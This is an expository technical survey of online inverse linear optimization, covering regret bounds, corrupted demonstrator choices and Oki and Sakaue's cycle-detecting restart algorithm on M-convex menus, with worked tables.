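# Learning preferences from choices when an unknown number of them are wrong or corrupted

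## Learning an objective from choices, and what one bad choice does

Inverse optimization starts with decisions and looks for an objective under which they would be best, whereas ordinary optimization starts with an objective and looks for the best decision. Geophysicists were early users, working out the structure of the ground from seismic data. Others have since applied it to customers' purchases and to electricity markets. In the online version, the decisions arrive one at a time, and an algorithm must make a recommendation before seeing each one.

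Most of the theory assumes that the algorithm learns from the decisions of someone who never makes mistakes. But people misclick or get tired, and someone with access to the records can alter them. The algorithm receives no information about which records are bad or how many there are.

### The protocol

A navigation service is the standard example, from Gollapudi, Guruganesh and colleagues (2021), in *Contextual Recommendations and Low-Regret Cutting-Plane Algorithms*. A driver wants to get across town and several routes exist. Each has a travel time, an amount of traffic, a number of turns and a length, so a route is a vector x of d numbers. The driver (the demonstrator) weighs these features by a hidden objective vector w*, and a route is worth ⟨w*, x⟩, the sum of its features multiplied by their weights. The service (the learner) does not know w*. Each round t goes as follows:

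1. A menu X_t of possible actions appears. It changes from round to round, and it may depend on everything that has happened so far.
2. The learner recommends an action x̂_t from the menu.
3. The demonstrator picks x_t, an action with the highest value ⟨w*, x⟩ on the menu, and the learner sees the pick.

The learner receives no other information, so it cannot tell what any route was worth or how much worse its own suggestion was. Gollapudi and colleagues call this problem contextual recommendation, while most other authors call it online inverse linear optimization. Nearly all the methods for it are proper learners, meaning they compute an estimate ŵ_t of w* before the menu appears and recommend the best action under that estimate.

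The yardstick is regret, the total value that the recommendations lose over T rounds:

R_T = Σ ⟨w*, x_t − x̂_t⟩, summed over t = 1, …, T.

While the demonstrator makes no mistakes, every term is zero or positive.

The learner cannot recover w* itself, for two reasons. First, doubling every weight changes no choice, so choices carry information only about the direction of w*, as Sakaue (2026) points out in *Simple Projection-Free Algorithm for Contextual Recommendation with Logarithmic Regret and Robustness*. Second, some weights may never affect a choice. If all the routes on every menu have the same number of turns, no amount of data reveals how much the driver dislikes turning. Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret*, judge a learner by its recommendations because objectives that lead to the same choices can never be told apart. A wrong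 estimate of a weight that never affects a choice does not make the recommendations any worse for the driver.

How much a single choice reveals depends on the shape of the menu. If the menu is a smooth curved body such as an ellipsoid, one optimal choice determines the direction of w*, as Oki and Sakaue (2026) observe in *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization*. Learning is harder when the menu is a finite list or a body with flat faces, because a cone of objectives would lead to the same choice.

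### The knowledge set, and the bounds without errors

Suppose the driver picks x_t when x was also available. Then ⟨w*, x_t − x⟩ ≥ 0, so we can rule out every candidate w that violates this inequality. The candidates that remain after all the picks so far form the knowledge set K_t. Each pick makes one or more flat cuts through the origin and removes everything on one side of each cut.

A natural learner takes the centre of gravity of K_t as its estimate. When its recommendation turns out wrong, the cut passes through the centre or leaves it on the discarded side, and a theorem of Grünbaum guarantees that the cut removes at least a fraction 1/e (about 37%) of the volume. Regret can still be large when the volume is small, because two objectives at the far ends of a long thin set can disagree badly about a menu. Gollapudi and colleagues therefore take the centre of a slightly fattened set,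 K_t plus a ball of radius 1/T. The fattened set always contains a ball of that radius, whose volume is proportional to T^(−d), so it can shrink by a constant factor only about d log T times. Rounds that fail to shrink it have a tiny loss, so the total regret is at most a constant times d log T.

The first bound was weaker and used a different method. Andreas Bärmann, Sebastian Pokutta and Oskar Schneider began the online study of the problem in 2017, and the full version of their work is Bärmann, Martin and colleagues (2018), *An Online-Learning Approach to Inverse Optimization*. They use standard online methods such as gradient descent. The estimate ŵ_t rates the recommendation x̂_t at least as high as the pick x_t, so ⟨ŵ_t, x̂_t − x_t⟩ is never negative. Adding these terms to the regret therefore cannot lower it, and gives Σ ⟨ŵ_t − w*, x̂_t − x_t⟩, which gradient descent keeps to order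 √T.

Omar Besbes, Yuri Fonseca and Ilan Lobel proved a bound of order d⁴ log T in 2021, and Gollapudi and colleagues proved one of order d log T the same year. With d = 10, a million rounds and all constants set to one, √T is 1,000, d⁴ log T is about 138,000 and d log T is about 138. The d⁴ log T bound improves on √T only for very long runs or very few features. Gollapudi and colleagues also proved a bound that does not depend on T, but it is exponential in d log d and equals ten billion for ten features, again with constants set to one.

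The centroid method is also slow, because it keeps a constraint for every past round. Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2025), in *Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, kept regret of order d log T with an update whose running time does not grow with T, and Sakaue's projection-free algorithm then made the update faster still. Several methods from later in 2026 remove T from the bound. Logarithmic regret is possible here because each pick gives the learner a lot of information. In the related problem of stochastic linear bandits, where the learner sees a noisy reward for its own action instead of a pick, regret of order d√T is unavoidable.

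### One false choice

The cutting argument depends on w* being in the knowledge set. A two-feature example shows what happens when a false pick throws it out.

Suppose the features are speed and quiet. Only the direction of w* matters, so we can write the weights as p and 1 − p, and let the true p be 0.6. Every menu has two routes, a fast one with features (1 − θ, 0) and a quiet one with features (0, θ), where θ varies by menu. The fast route is worth p(1 − θ) and the quiet one (1 − p)θ, a difference of p − θ. An honest pick therefore shows whether the true p is above or below θ, so the knowledge set is an interval. The learner uses the midpoint of this interval as its estimate of p.

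When all picks are honest, this learner errs only if θ falls between the midpoint of its interval and the true p. Each error therefore adds at most half the interval's width to the regret and at least halves the interval. Since the interval starts with width 1, total regret never exceeds 1, however long the run.

Now let the first pick be false, and every later one honest:

| Round | θ | Learner's p | Recommended | Recorded pick | Value lost | Knowledge set afterwards |
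|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 (a tie) | fast | quiet (false) | 0 | 0 to 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.25 | quiet | fast | 0.34 | 0.26 to 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.39 | 0.38 | quiet | fast | 0.21 | 0.39 to 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.445 | quiet | fast | 0.15 | 0.45 to 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.48 | 0.475 | quiet | fast | 0.12 | 0.48 to 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.495 | 0.49 | quiet | fast | 0.105 | 0.495 to 0.50 |

The true value 0.6 left the set in round 1 and cannot come back. The menus continue in the same way, with each θ slightly above the learner's midpoint and below 0.5, and the learner loses more than 0.1 in every round. After a thousand rounds it has lost about a hundred units because of a single mistake in which the driver lost 0.1.

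Nothing in the data shows that a pick was false. A driver with p just under 0.5 would have made every one of these picks, so a consistency test (a check whether any single objective explains the data) passes in every round. If a menu with θ = 0.55 had appeared, the honest pick would have contradicted the false one and emptied the set, and the learner would have known that something was wrong. Methods that restart on a contradiction need menus that eventually force one, and these menus don't produce any.

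The menus in the table are adversarial, and random menus would usually reveal the problem. But the protocol lets menus depend on the history, and all the bounds above hold for the worst such sequence. Cai and colleagues find the same failure in their own gradient method, which keeps no knowledge set. Once corruption has pushed the estimate too far for the method's remaining steps to bring it back, the method incurs a loss in every later round, even if all the later answers are honest.

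### Two measures of corruption

A round is corrupted if the recorded pick is not optimal for w*, whatever the reason. Oki and Sakaue use the corruption count C, the number of corrupted rounds. Sakaue and colleagues (2025) use the cumulative suboptimality D, which they write as Δ_T. It is the total gap in value between the best options on the menus and the demonstrator's picks.

C and D can differ greatly. A commuter who ignores small differences might make 10,000 trips, each time choosing a route worth 0.0001 less than the best. Every round is then corrupted, so C is 10,000, but D is only 1. If another commuter chooses perfectly on 9,999 trips and the record of one other trip is altered to show a route worth 1 less than the best, C and D are both 1. A guarantee in terms of C is worthless for the first commuter because it permits a loss in every round.

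If no single round can lose more than 1, then D is at most C. D is then the more informative measure, because a bound in terms of D implies one in terms of C, but not the reverse. C is still natural for tampering, where an attacker can alter a few records and the damage per record could be anything. Neither measures the harm to a careless learner, as in the table above, where C was 1 and D only 0.1.

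Cai and colleagues use a third measure, which depends on the learner's recommendation as well as the menu. Roughly, a round adds to their total only if the recorded pick is worse, by the demonstrator's own objective, than what the learner recommended, and the amount added is how much worse it is. A poor pick that still beats the recommendation adds nothing, because it points the learner in the right direction. They also write C for this total, but it is not a count of rounds.

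### Regret against which actions?

Once picks can be bad, the definition of regret splits in two. One can compare the recommendations with the observed picks, as in the formula for R_T, or with the best actions on the menus. The gap between the two is exactly the value the demonstrator lost:

regret against optimal actions = regret against observed actions + D.

When the loss per round is bounded, D is at most of order C, so the two versions differ by at most order C. In round 1 of the table, the learner recommended the fast route, which was the best one, so its regret against the optimum was 0. Its regret against the recorded pick was −0.1 because the recorded pick was worse than the fast route.

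Sakaue and colleagues (2025) prefer the observed version because the loss against optimal actions can be large whatever the learner does. If the recorded action is the zero vector in every round, the records contain no information about w*, and in the worst case that loss grows in proportion to T. A small regret against observed actions means only that the recommendations were nearly optimal if the demonstrator was.

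This choice affects which bounds are possible. Bärmann's √T argument relies only on the optimality of x̂_t under ŵ_t, not on that of x_t, so the bound against observed actions holds under any amount of corruption. Dong, Chen and Zeng (2018), in *Generalized Inverse Optimization through Online Learning*, describe the 2017 method as one for noiseless data and built their own for noisy decisions. They measure error by the squared distance between predicted and recorded decisions, which is not comparable with regret in value. For a faster rate, Sakaue and colleagues have a method that does not require knowing D and whose regret against observed actions is of order d log T + √(D · d log T). Against optimal actions, one must add D itself to the bound, so the square-root dependence on D no longer helps much.

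Oki and Sakaue remark that regret against observed actions is also of order C in the worst case, and conclude that the two versions of regret admit the same bounds up to constants. The conclusion is correct for bounds that already contain a term of order C, like theirs, but the remark is too strong as a lower bound for every learner. With d = 10, a million rounds, C = D = 100,000 and constants again set to one, the square-root bound is about 3,900, far below C. So the first thing to check about a later result with a square root is which regret it bounds.

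### What corruption must cost, and not knowing C

When loss is measured against the optimal actions, a loss of order C is unavoidable. This follows from comparing two possible worlds, one where w* is a unit vector v and one where it is −v. For the first C rounds the menu is v/2 and −v/2, so the right action is worth 1 more than the wrong one, and the recorded pick is always v/2. These records are honest in the first world, but in the second an adversary has altered all C of them. The learner receives the same data in both worlds, so it makes the same recommendations, and each recommendation loses 1 in exactly one of the worlds. The total losses in the two worlds therefore add up to C, and a learner that loses at most r on the honest records must lose at least C − r on the altered ones.

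A learner is adaptive to corruption if its guarantee scales with the actual amount of corruption, even though nobody gives it a bound. Other methods ask the user for a corruption budget, as Cai and colleagues' method does to set its step size. If the user enters 1,000 and the true amount is 3, the guarantee is the one for 1,000. If the user enters 3 and the true amount is 1,000, there is no guarantee. Adaptivity is valuable because nobody knows how many records are bad.

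Not knowing the corruption budget C can also increase regret. In contextual pricing, a related problem where a seller posts prices and learns only whether the buyer accepts, *Decoupling Corruption and Horizon in Robust Contextual Pricing* (2026) proves that no algorithm can guarantee, without being given C, regret of order C plus a term growing more slowly than log² T, with probability at least 1 − 1/T. This holds even with a single feature and for randomized algorithms. The result does not carry over to learning from picks, where *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* (Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2026) gives a regret bound to which corruption only adds a term, without requiring C to be known.

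How corruption enters a bound matters as much as whether the learner must know it. Suppose a method has regret B on clean data. An additive guarantee is of order B + C: each corrupted round costs a constant. A multiplicative one is of order (C + 1)B, as if each corrupted round could waste everything learned so far (the +1 keeps the clean bound when C = 0). Oki and Sakaue's guarantee is of this kind, with B = d log d, for a special class of menus. For ten features d log d is about 23. With constants set to one the bounds compare like this:

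| Corrupted rounds C | Additive, B + C | Multiplicative, (C + 1)B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23 | 23 |
| 1 | 24 | 46 |
| 20 | 43 | 484 |
| 100 | 123 | 2,326 |

If each round adds at most 1 to regret, total regret over T rounds is at most T, so a bound is informative only when it is below T. With 100 corrupted rounds, the multiplicative bound becomes informative after about 2,300 rounds and the additive bound after 123.

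### The floor set by the number of features

Every learner incurs some regret, even with a perfect demonstrator, because it has to discover each weight. Suppose round i offers only two actions, +e_i and −e_i, where e_i is the vector with 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere, and fair coin flips set the signs of the weights. Earlier rounds then give no information about the sign of weight i, so any learner, randomized or not, is wrong half the time on average.

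The total expected loss depends on how w* is scaled. If the entries of w* are +1 or −1, a wrong recommendation incurs a loss of 2, the expected loss is 1 per round, and the total after d rounds is d. If w* must lie in the unit ball, its entries can only be ±1/√d, so each loss shrinks by a factor of √d and the total is √d. The lower bounds of order d and order √d are therefore the same theorem at different scales. Sakaue and colleagues (2025) proved the order-d version, with smaller weights and correspondingly longer actions. *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (Sakaue, 2026) states the unit-ball version for every T ≥ d.

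Regret bounds should be compared only after checking that they use the same units. For 100 features, the lower bound on regret is 100 when the weights have size 1 and 10 when they lie in the unit ball. Regret of order d is therefore the best possible in the first scaling, but is a factor of √d above the lower bound in the second. Oki and Sakaue's d log d bound belongs to the first scaling because they bound the loss per round by a constant, and there it is within a factor of log d of optimal. Cai and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues work in the unit ball, and *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization* (Sakaue, 2026) also states the main comparison with D there. In the unit ball, the lower bound for dimension and corruption together is of order √d + C, where C is Cai and colleagues' total violation.

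## Learning the order of items from error-free choices

Oki and Sakaue handle incorrect choices by restarting a simpler algorithm, which assumes that every choice is correct. They presented both algorithms at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. The simpler algorithm works on menus where each choice reveals that some items are worth more than others, so the learner only has to find their order. A finite number of items has a finite number of possible orders, so the learner makes a limited number of mistakes, however long it runs.

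### Menus that allow swaps

Each action here is a combination of d items, with x(i) units of item i. One unit of item i is worth w*(i) to the demonstrator.

The simplest case is choosing m of d items, as when a reader may borrow five of the ten books on a shelf. The reader could swap any borrowed book for any book left on the shelf.

Spanning trees are a less obvious case. A company wants to connect several towns with as few cables as possible, so an action is a set of cables that links all the towns without forming a loop. Removing one cable splits the network into two parts, and any other cable between those parts can replace it.

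The items can also come in several units. For example, a shopper might fill a box with exactly twelve bottles from six wines, taking at most four of each. One bottle can replace another as long as no wine exceeds its limit. If the shopper may leave part of the box empty, we can add "empty space" as a seventh item worth zero.

All these menus are M-convex sets. A nonempty set X of integer vectors is M-convex if, for any two actions x and y in X and every item i of which x has more units than y, there is an item j of which x has fewer units than y, such that x − e_i + e_j and y + e_i − e_j are both in X. In other words, replacing a unit of i with a unit of j in x, and doing the reverse in y, gives two actions that are still on the menu. All actions in an M-convex set therefore contain the same total number of units, a property that *A Survey of Fundamental Operations on Discrete Convex Functions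 of Various Kinds* (2019) uses to define these sets.

Many menus are not M-convex. If a shop sells only two fixed packages, one with items A and B and the other with C and D, a customer cannot swap A for C alone. The driver's routes are not M-convex either if we treat each route as a set of road segments, because exchanging one segment for another usually leaves a gap in the route.

### What one choice reveals

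On an M-convex menu, an action is optimal exactly when no feasible swap of one unit improves it. *Discrete Decreasing Minimization, Part II* (2018) gives a more general version, called the M-optimality criterion.

One direction holds because an action that a swap can improve is not optimal. For the other, suppose x is not optimal, and let y be an optimal action that differs from x in the fewest units. Let i be an item that x has more of than y does. By the definition, there is an item j for which x − e_i + e_j and y + e_i − e_j are both feasible. The second action is closer to x than y is, so it cannot be optimal, and i is therefore worth less than j. Replacing a unit of i with a unit of j then improves x.

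The learner can therefore infer comparisons from each pick. If the demonstrator picked x and could have replaced a unit of i with a unit of j, then w*(i) ≥ w*(j). Oki and Sakaue assume that no two items have the same value, which makes the inequality strict. A reader who borrows five of ten books reveals 25 comparisons, one for each pair of a borrowed book and a book left behind. In the shop with two fixed packages, a pick shows only that A and B together are worth at least as much as C and D together, so the learner can't infer the order of any two items from it.

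### The arrow graph

The learner records these comparisons in a graph with one node per item, where an arrow from i to j means that i is worth more than j. The graph starts without arrows. Oki and Sakaue then repeat these steps in every round:

1. Choose weights ŵ_t, all different, that give i a higher weight than j whenever there is an arrow from i to j.
2. Recommend the action on the menu with the highest value under ŵ_t.
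3. Observe the pick x_t. For every feasible swap that removes a unit of i from x_t and adds a unit of j, add an arrow from i to j.

Step 1 is always possible when all picks are correct. The arrows can't form a cycle, because a cycle would make an item worth more than itself. The learner can therefore list the items with a topological sort, which repeatedly removes an item that no remaining arrow points to, and then assign weights in descending order down the list.

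Suppose items A, B, C and D are worth 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, and the learner starts with the reverse order. The last column counts how many of the 24 possible orders fit all the arrows so far.

| Round | Menu | Learner's order | Recommended | Picked | Value lost | New arrows | Orders left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | two of A, B, C | D, C, B, A | B and C | A and B | 0.5 | A→C, B→C | 8 |
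| 2 | one of A, D | D, B, A, C | D | A | 0.7 | A→D | 5 |
| 3 | two of B, C, D | B, A, D, C | B and D | B and C | 0.2 | B→D, C→D | 2 |
| 4 | one of A, B | B, A, C, D | B | A | 0.2 | A→B | 1 |

After four mistakes and a total regret of 1.6, the learner has found the full order of the items. This order is enough for it to avoid further mistakes on any M-convex menu of these items, even though it has not learned their values.

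If two items have equal values, error-free picks can produce arrows in both directions. Such arrows show that the values are equal, so the learner can treat the two items as one.

### Counting pairs

The first bound holds because every mistake adds an arrow. If a round adds no arrow, then every feasible swap at the pick x_t already had its arrow, and the learner's weights ŵ_t respect all of these arrows. No swap therefore improves x_t under ŵ_t, so x_t is optimal for those weights.

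The learner must then have recommended x_t, because an M-convex menu has only one best action when the items' weights all differ. If there were two, the definition of M-convexity would give items i and j that could be swapped one way in the first action and the opposite way in the second. Since i and j have different weights, one of these swaps would produce a better action than either of the two.

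Each pair of items gets at most one arrow, so the learner makes at most d(d − 1)/2 mistakes. Oki and Sakaue bound the loss in any round by a constant, which gives regret of order d².

An unlucky learner can make all of these mistakes. Suppose every menu offers two items, and the first menu pairs the most valuable item with the least valuable. Later menus offer pairs that are closer and closer together in the true order, with neighbours last. The earlier arrows never settle a later comparison, so at each menu some permitted order gives the wrong answer. With 20 items, this allows 190 mistakes. This can happen because step 1 lets the learner choose any order that fits the arrows.

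### The centre of gravity

Oki and Sakaue's refinement removes this freedom by choosing ŵ_t as the centre of gravity of P_t, the set of all weight vectors that have entries between 0 and 1 and respect the arrows. If some weights are equal, a tiny shift within P_t separates them.

The cube of all weight vectors splits into d! pieces of equal volume, one for each order of the items, and P_t consists of the pieces whose orders fit the arrows. The centre of gravity of P_t therefore ranks each item by its average position over all the orders still possible. After round 1 of the example, eight orders remain, in which A and B have an average position of 1.875, D of 2.5 and C of 3.75. So the refined learner would have recommended A over D in round 2 and avoided the worst mistake in the table.

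Oki and Sakaue bound the number of mistakes using Grünbaum's theorem, as Gollapudi and colleagues did. In the version in *Multidimensional Binary Search for Contextual Decision-Making* (2016), each side of a cut through the centroid keeps at least 1/e of the volume. Pointed shapes give the most uneven splits. In a triangle, a cut through the centroid parallel to the base leaves 4/9 of the area on the tip's side, and the tip's share of a cone falls towards 1/e as the dimension grows.

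When the refined learner makes a mistake, at least one new arrow i→j contradicts its weights, because otherwise the pick would have been optimal for those weights. The new arrow removes every weight vector that ranks j above i. The centre of gravity is among these vectors, so the arrow removes at least 1/e of the volume and leaves at most 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.

The volume never falls below 1/d! of the cube, because the piece for the true order always fits the arrows and makes up that fraction. After M mistakes, (1 − 1/e)^M must therefore be at least 1/d!, so M is at most ln(d!)/0.459. Since ln(d!) grows like d log d, both the number of mistakes and the regret are at most of order d log d.

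| Items d | Pairs, d(d − 1)/2 | Most mistakes with the centre of gravity |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 45 | 32 |
| 20 | 190 | 92 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 793 |

Oki and Sakaue do not need to fatten the set, the step that put log T in Gollapudi and colleagues' bound for general menus. On M-convex menus, every cut compares two items, so the smallest piece that cuts can produce is the region for a single order, and its volume does not depend on T.

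A finite regret bound polynomial in d no longer requires M-convexity. Cai and colleagues credit Dewasurendra with the first bound of order d for arbitrary menus and give an efficient method with a bound of the same order. Sakaue's bound for arbitrary menus is of order √d when weights and actions lie in the unit ball. But finite regret does not imply finitely many mistakes, since infinitely many small losses can have a finite sum, and Sakaue does not claim that the number of wrong recommendations is finite. For M-convex menus, the bound of 92 mistakes for 20 items holds however small the losses are.

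### The cost of computing the centre

Computing the centre of gravity exactly is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Oki and Sakaue approximate it with a random walk inside P_t. In theory this takes about d⁶ steps per round, ignoring logarithmic factors, or 64 million when d = 20. The topological sort takes only about d² steps. Both versions also need up to d(d − 1) queries to check which swaps the menu allows.

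The approximation also weakens the bound. At the accuracy that Oki and Sakaue use as their example, each mistake is guaranteed to remove only half as much volume, a fraction 1/(2e). For 20 items, the volume bound is then 208 mistakes, which is worse than the 190 from counting pairs. The pair bound still holds, because the approximate centre also respects the arrows, but the volume bound improves on it only for 24 or more items. So for a menu of moderate size, the theory gives little reason to use the random walk at this accuracy.

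*Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping* (Kitaoka, 2026) gets nearly the same regret bound without a centre of gravity. It uses the online Newton step, a gradient method that takes shorter steps in directions where it has already made many corrections. Let L be the largest distance between a correct pick and another action on its menu. Kitaoka's regret bound is of order L·d·log(dL), compared with L·d·log d for Oki and Sakaue's in the same units. Kitaoka's bound on the number of mistakes is much weaker, of order L·d³·log(dL) when the weights are nonnegative and sum to one. The topological sort therefore has the better guarantee on the number of wrong recommendations, while Kitaoka's analysis is competitive on total value. Kitaoka's results also assume that every pick is correct.

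### The synthetic experiment

Oki and Sakaue tested both versions on simulated choices among 20 items. In each of 5,000 rounds, ten items were available and the demonstrator chose the best five. They compared the results with those of the online Newton step and of online gradient descent, the method behind the original √T bound. For the centre of gravity, they used random walks of 100, 1,000 or 10,000 steps, far fewer than the theory requires. The table gives average regret over five trials, with 95% confidence intervals.

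| Method | Regret | Time per round |
|---|---|---|
| Arrow graph, topological sort | 1.640 ± 0.339 | 11 µs |
| Arrow graph, centre of gravity, 100 steps | 1.677 ± 0.260 | 23 µs |
| Arrow graph, centre of gravity, 1,000 steps | 1.491 ± 0.156 | 120 µs |
| Arrow graph, centre of gravity, 10,000 steps | 1.201 ± 0.382 | 1.1 ms |
| Online Newton step | 3.510 ± 0.776 | 70 µs |
| Online gradient descent | 4.848 ± 1.105 | 4 µs |

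Using the order of the items clearly helps. The topological sort has less than half the regret of the online Newton step and runs about six times as fast. The evidence for the centre of gravity is weaker. Its average regret falls as the walk gets longer, but even the longest walk's interval overlaps the topological sort's, and it takes 100 times as long.

These menus are also much easier than the worst case. Each pick reveals 25 of the 190 comparisons, so a few dozen rounds can settle most of the order, even though many comparisons repeat earlier ones. Two-item menus, which reveal one comparison at a time, would better test the difference between the two versions. The experiment had no corrupted feedback, so it did not test the restarts.

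## Contradictory choices as proof of corruption, and restarting after them

The learner can use the arrow graph only while its arrows agree. If one recorded pick puts item 1 above item 2 and another puts item 2 above item 1, no list of the items respects both arrows, and the topological sort cannot finish. When all the weights differ, error-free picks never contradict each other this way, so Oki and Sakaue treat a contradiction as proof that some pick was false. Their learner then deletes all its arrows and starts again. It can do this without knowing the number of corrupted rounds, C.

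### The cycle test

A contradiction can also involve more than two items, as in the cycle 1→2→3→1. Any cycle would make an item worth more than itself, so at least one of the picks that form it must be false. Checking only for pairs of items with arrows in both directions would miss longer cycles, because three picks can contradict each other even when no two of them do.

Conversely, if the arrows contain no cycle, the topological sort finds weights that respect all of them. Under these weights no feasible swap improves any recorded pick, so on M-convex menus every pick is optimal. The arrows therefore contain a cycle exactly when no objective with distinct weights explains all the picks, so searching for cycles is a complete consistency test. An error-free demonstrator could have produced any record that passes, so no other test could find more errors in the same picks without outside knowledge.

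A depth-first search can test for a cycle in only about d² steps, or 400 for 20 items. It follows arrows from item to item and finds a cycle if it returns to an item on its current path. The learner can skip the test whenever its recommendation matches the pick. Its weights then already respect both the arrows that the pick adds and all the older ones, so there can't be a cycle.

Faster methods exist for graphs that grow one arrow at a time. *A New Approach to Incremental Cycle Detection and Related Problems* (Bender, Gilbert and colleagues, 2011) gives one that takes about d² log d steps in total to process all the arrows added to the graph. With constants set to one, that is about 1,700 steps for 20 items, however many rounds it takes to collect the arrows. The saving matters little here, because the learner still has to check up to 380 possible swaps in every round to find out which arrows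 to add.

### Restarting

The restart adds one step to the error-free routine. The learner still uses the centre of gravity of P_t, the set of weight vectors that are consistent with the learner's arrows, to make recommendations, and still adds arrows after each pick. If the arrows then contain a cycle, the learner deletes all of them, including those it has just added, and P_t becomes the whole cube again.

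Oki and Sakaue illustrate this with three items whose values decrease from item 1 to item 3, say 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. Each menu offers two of the items, and the pick in round 2 is false.

| Round | Menu | Recommended | Recorded pick | Loss against the pick | Loss against the best item | Arrows before any restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 or 2 | 2 (a tie) | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1→2 |
| 2 | 2 or 3 | 3 | 3 (false) | 0 | 0.3 | 1→2, 3→2 |
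| 3 | 1 or 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1→2, 3→2 |
| 4 | 2 or 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1→2, 3→2, 2→3 |

In round 1 the learner has no information, and we let it break the tie the wrong way. The pick then shows that item 1 beats item 2. Three orders remain possible, and item 3 has a better average position in them than item 2. The learner therefore mistakenly recommends item 3 in round 2. The false pick is also item 3, which adds a false arrow from 3 to 2 to the record.

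This false arrow does no harm in round 3, because the menu offers items 1 and 2 and the arrow between them is true. The recommendation is right, and the pick adds nothing new. The learner first follows the false arrow in round 4, when it recommends item 3 over item 2. The honest pick then adds the arrow from 2 to 3, which closes the cycle 2→3→2 two rounds after the false arrow entered.

The learner then deletes all three arrows, although two of them are true. If the next menu offers items 1 and 2 again, the learner faces the same tie as in round 1 and may lose another 0.4, even though the demonstrator has already answered this question twice.

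### Why the bound holds

Oki and Sakaue prove that this learner's regret is at most of order (C + 1)·d log d. Their proof divides the rounds into stretches, each running from one restart to the next. It bounds the number of stretches and then the number of mistakes in each, where a mistake is a recommendation that differs from the recorded pick.

Each restart follows a cycle, and each cycle requires a false pick in the same stretch. The stretches do not overlap, so no false pick can account for two restarts. There are therefore at most C restarts and C + 1 stretches. To keep this limit, the learner deletes the arrows from the pick that closed the cycle. If it kept them and that pick was false, the pick could later help close a second cycle, and the limit would rise to 2C restarts.

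A round that adds no arrow incurs no loss, even if earlier picks were false. The proof for the error-free case still works: the pick in such a round is the best action under any weights that respect the learner's arrows, so the learner must have recommended it. This proof doesn't require the arrows to be true, only free of cycles, because otherwise no such weights would exist.

Each mistake still removes at least 1/e of the volume of P_t, whether the new arrows are true or false. As long as the arrows form no cycle, the volume also stays at or above 1/d! of the cube, even if a false arrow has removed the piece for the true order. This is because at least one order still fits all the arrows, and the piece for any order has the same volume. The old limit on mistakes therefore applies to each stretch until a pick closes a cycle.

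For 20 items, the limit is 92 mistakes before a pick closes a cycle. That pick always adds one more mistake, because a recommendation that matches the pick cannot lead to a cycle. The limit doesn't cover this mistake, because once the cycle closes, no order fits the picks and the volume argument no longer applies. With C = 3, there are up to four stretches of 92 mistakes and three picks that close cycles, so the total is at most 4 × 92 + 3 = 371 mistakes.

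The restart also works with the cheaper version of the learner, which uses any order that fits the arrows. A stretch then has at most 190 mistakes before a cycle, one for each pair of items:

| Corrupted rounds C | Most mistakes, centre of gravity | Most mistakes, any fitting order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92 | 190 |
| 1 | 185 | 381 |
| 3 | 371 | 763 |
| 10 | 1,022 | 2,100 |
| 100 | 9,392 | 19,290 |

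The table's bound for the centre of gravity holds when the centre is computed exactly. For the random walk, Oki and Sakaue prove a bound of the same order on the expected regret. They allow the walk to fail with probability 1/T² in each round, so the probability that it ever fails in T rounds is at most 1/T.

These numbers are based on comparing the recommendations with the recorded picks, so a recommendation that matches a false pick is not counted as a mistake, although it is not the best action. Round 2 of the example shows this. It happens in at most C rounds, so with three corrupted rounds and 20 items the learner fails to recommend the best action at most 374 times.

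Each corrupted round adds 93 to the limit on mistakes, so the guarantee is useful only if corruption is rare. In a run of 10,000 rounds with 1% corrupted, the limit is 9,392 mistakes, just under the number of rounds. With 2% corrupted, it is 18,692, which is more mistakes than the run could contain. With 100 items, the guarantee is useless if even one round in 794 is corrupted.

The learner should do much better than this on easier menus. In Oki and Sakaue's error-free simulation, the simple version's total loss was only about 1.6. A restart returns the learner to its initial state, so on similar menus each restart should add roughly that much loss again. Fifty restarts in 5,000 rounds would then add about 80, plus any loss from false arrows before a cycle exposes them. This is only a rough estimate, because nobody has published such a test with false picks.

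### An older version of the argument

The same proof appears in prediction from expert advice. Suppose n advisers predict every day whether the stock market will rise or fall. The halving algorithm follows the majority of the advisers who have never been wrong. Each of its mistakes eliminates at least half of the remaining advisers, so it makes at most log₂ n mistakes if one adviser is never wrong. If every adviser is eventually wrong, none remain, and the iterated version of the algorithm then readmits them all.

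Mądry, Duc and Dudeanu (2012) prove in *Theory Gems* that this algorithm makes at most (m + 1)(1 + log₂ n) − 1 mistakes, where m is the number of mistakes the best adviser makes. Every adviser, including the best one, errs at least once between two resets, so there are at most m resets. In the ordering problem, each possible order of the items corresponds to an adviser, and a cycle corresponds to an empty pool.

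The "1 +" in the formula of Mądry and colleagues counts the mistake that empties the pool. Roth (2021), in *Polynomial Weights I and II*, leaves it out and states a limit of (m + 1)·log₂ n, which is slightly too low. Suppose there are two advisers, one who always predicts a rise and one who always predicts a fall, and the algorithm predicts a fall when they tie. If the market rises, falls and rises, the algorithm is wrong on all three days. The first adviser is wrong only once, so Roth's limit is two mistakes, while that of Mądry and colleagues is three. For the restarting learner, the same correction adds only C mistakes to the total.

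Both sets of lecture notes criticise the resets for discarding everything the algorithm has learned. They then present methods that reduce an adviser's influence after an error instead of excluding the adviser. With these methods, the best adviser's errors add to the bound rather than multiply it.

### False picks that never close a cycle

Data can be corrupted even when the graph has no cycles. Suppose that whenever the demonstrator chooses item 2 over item 3, an attacker changes the record to item 3. The arrows never contradict each other, and the learner settles on the order 1, 3, 2. It then agrees with all the recorded picks, so its regret against them stops growing. But each time the menu offers only items 2 and 3, it picks item 3 and loses 0.3 compared with item 2. After a thousand such menus, it has lost about 300 without restarting.

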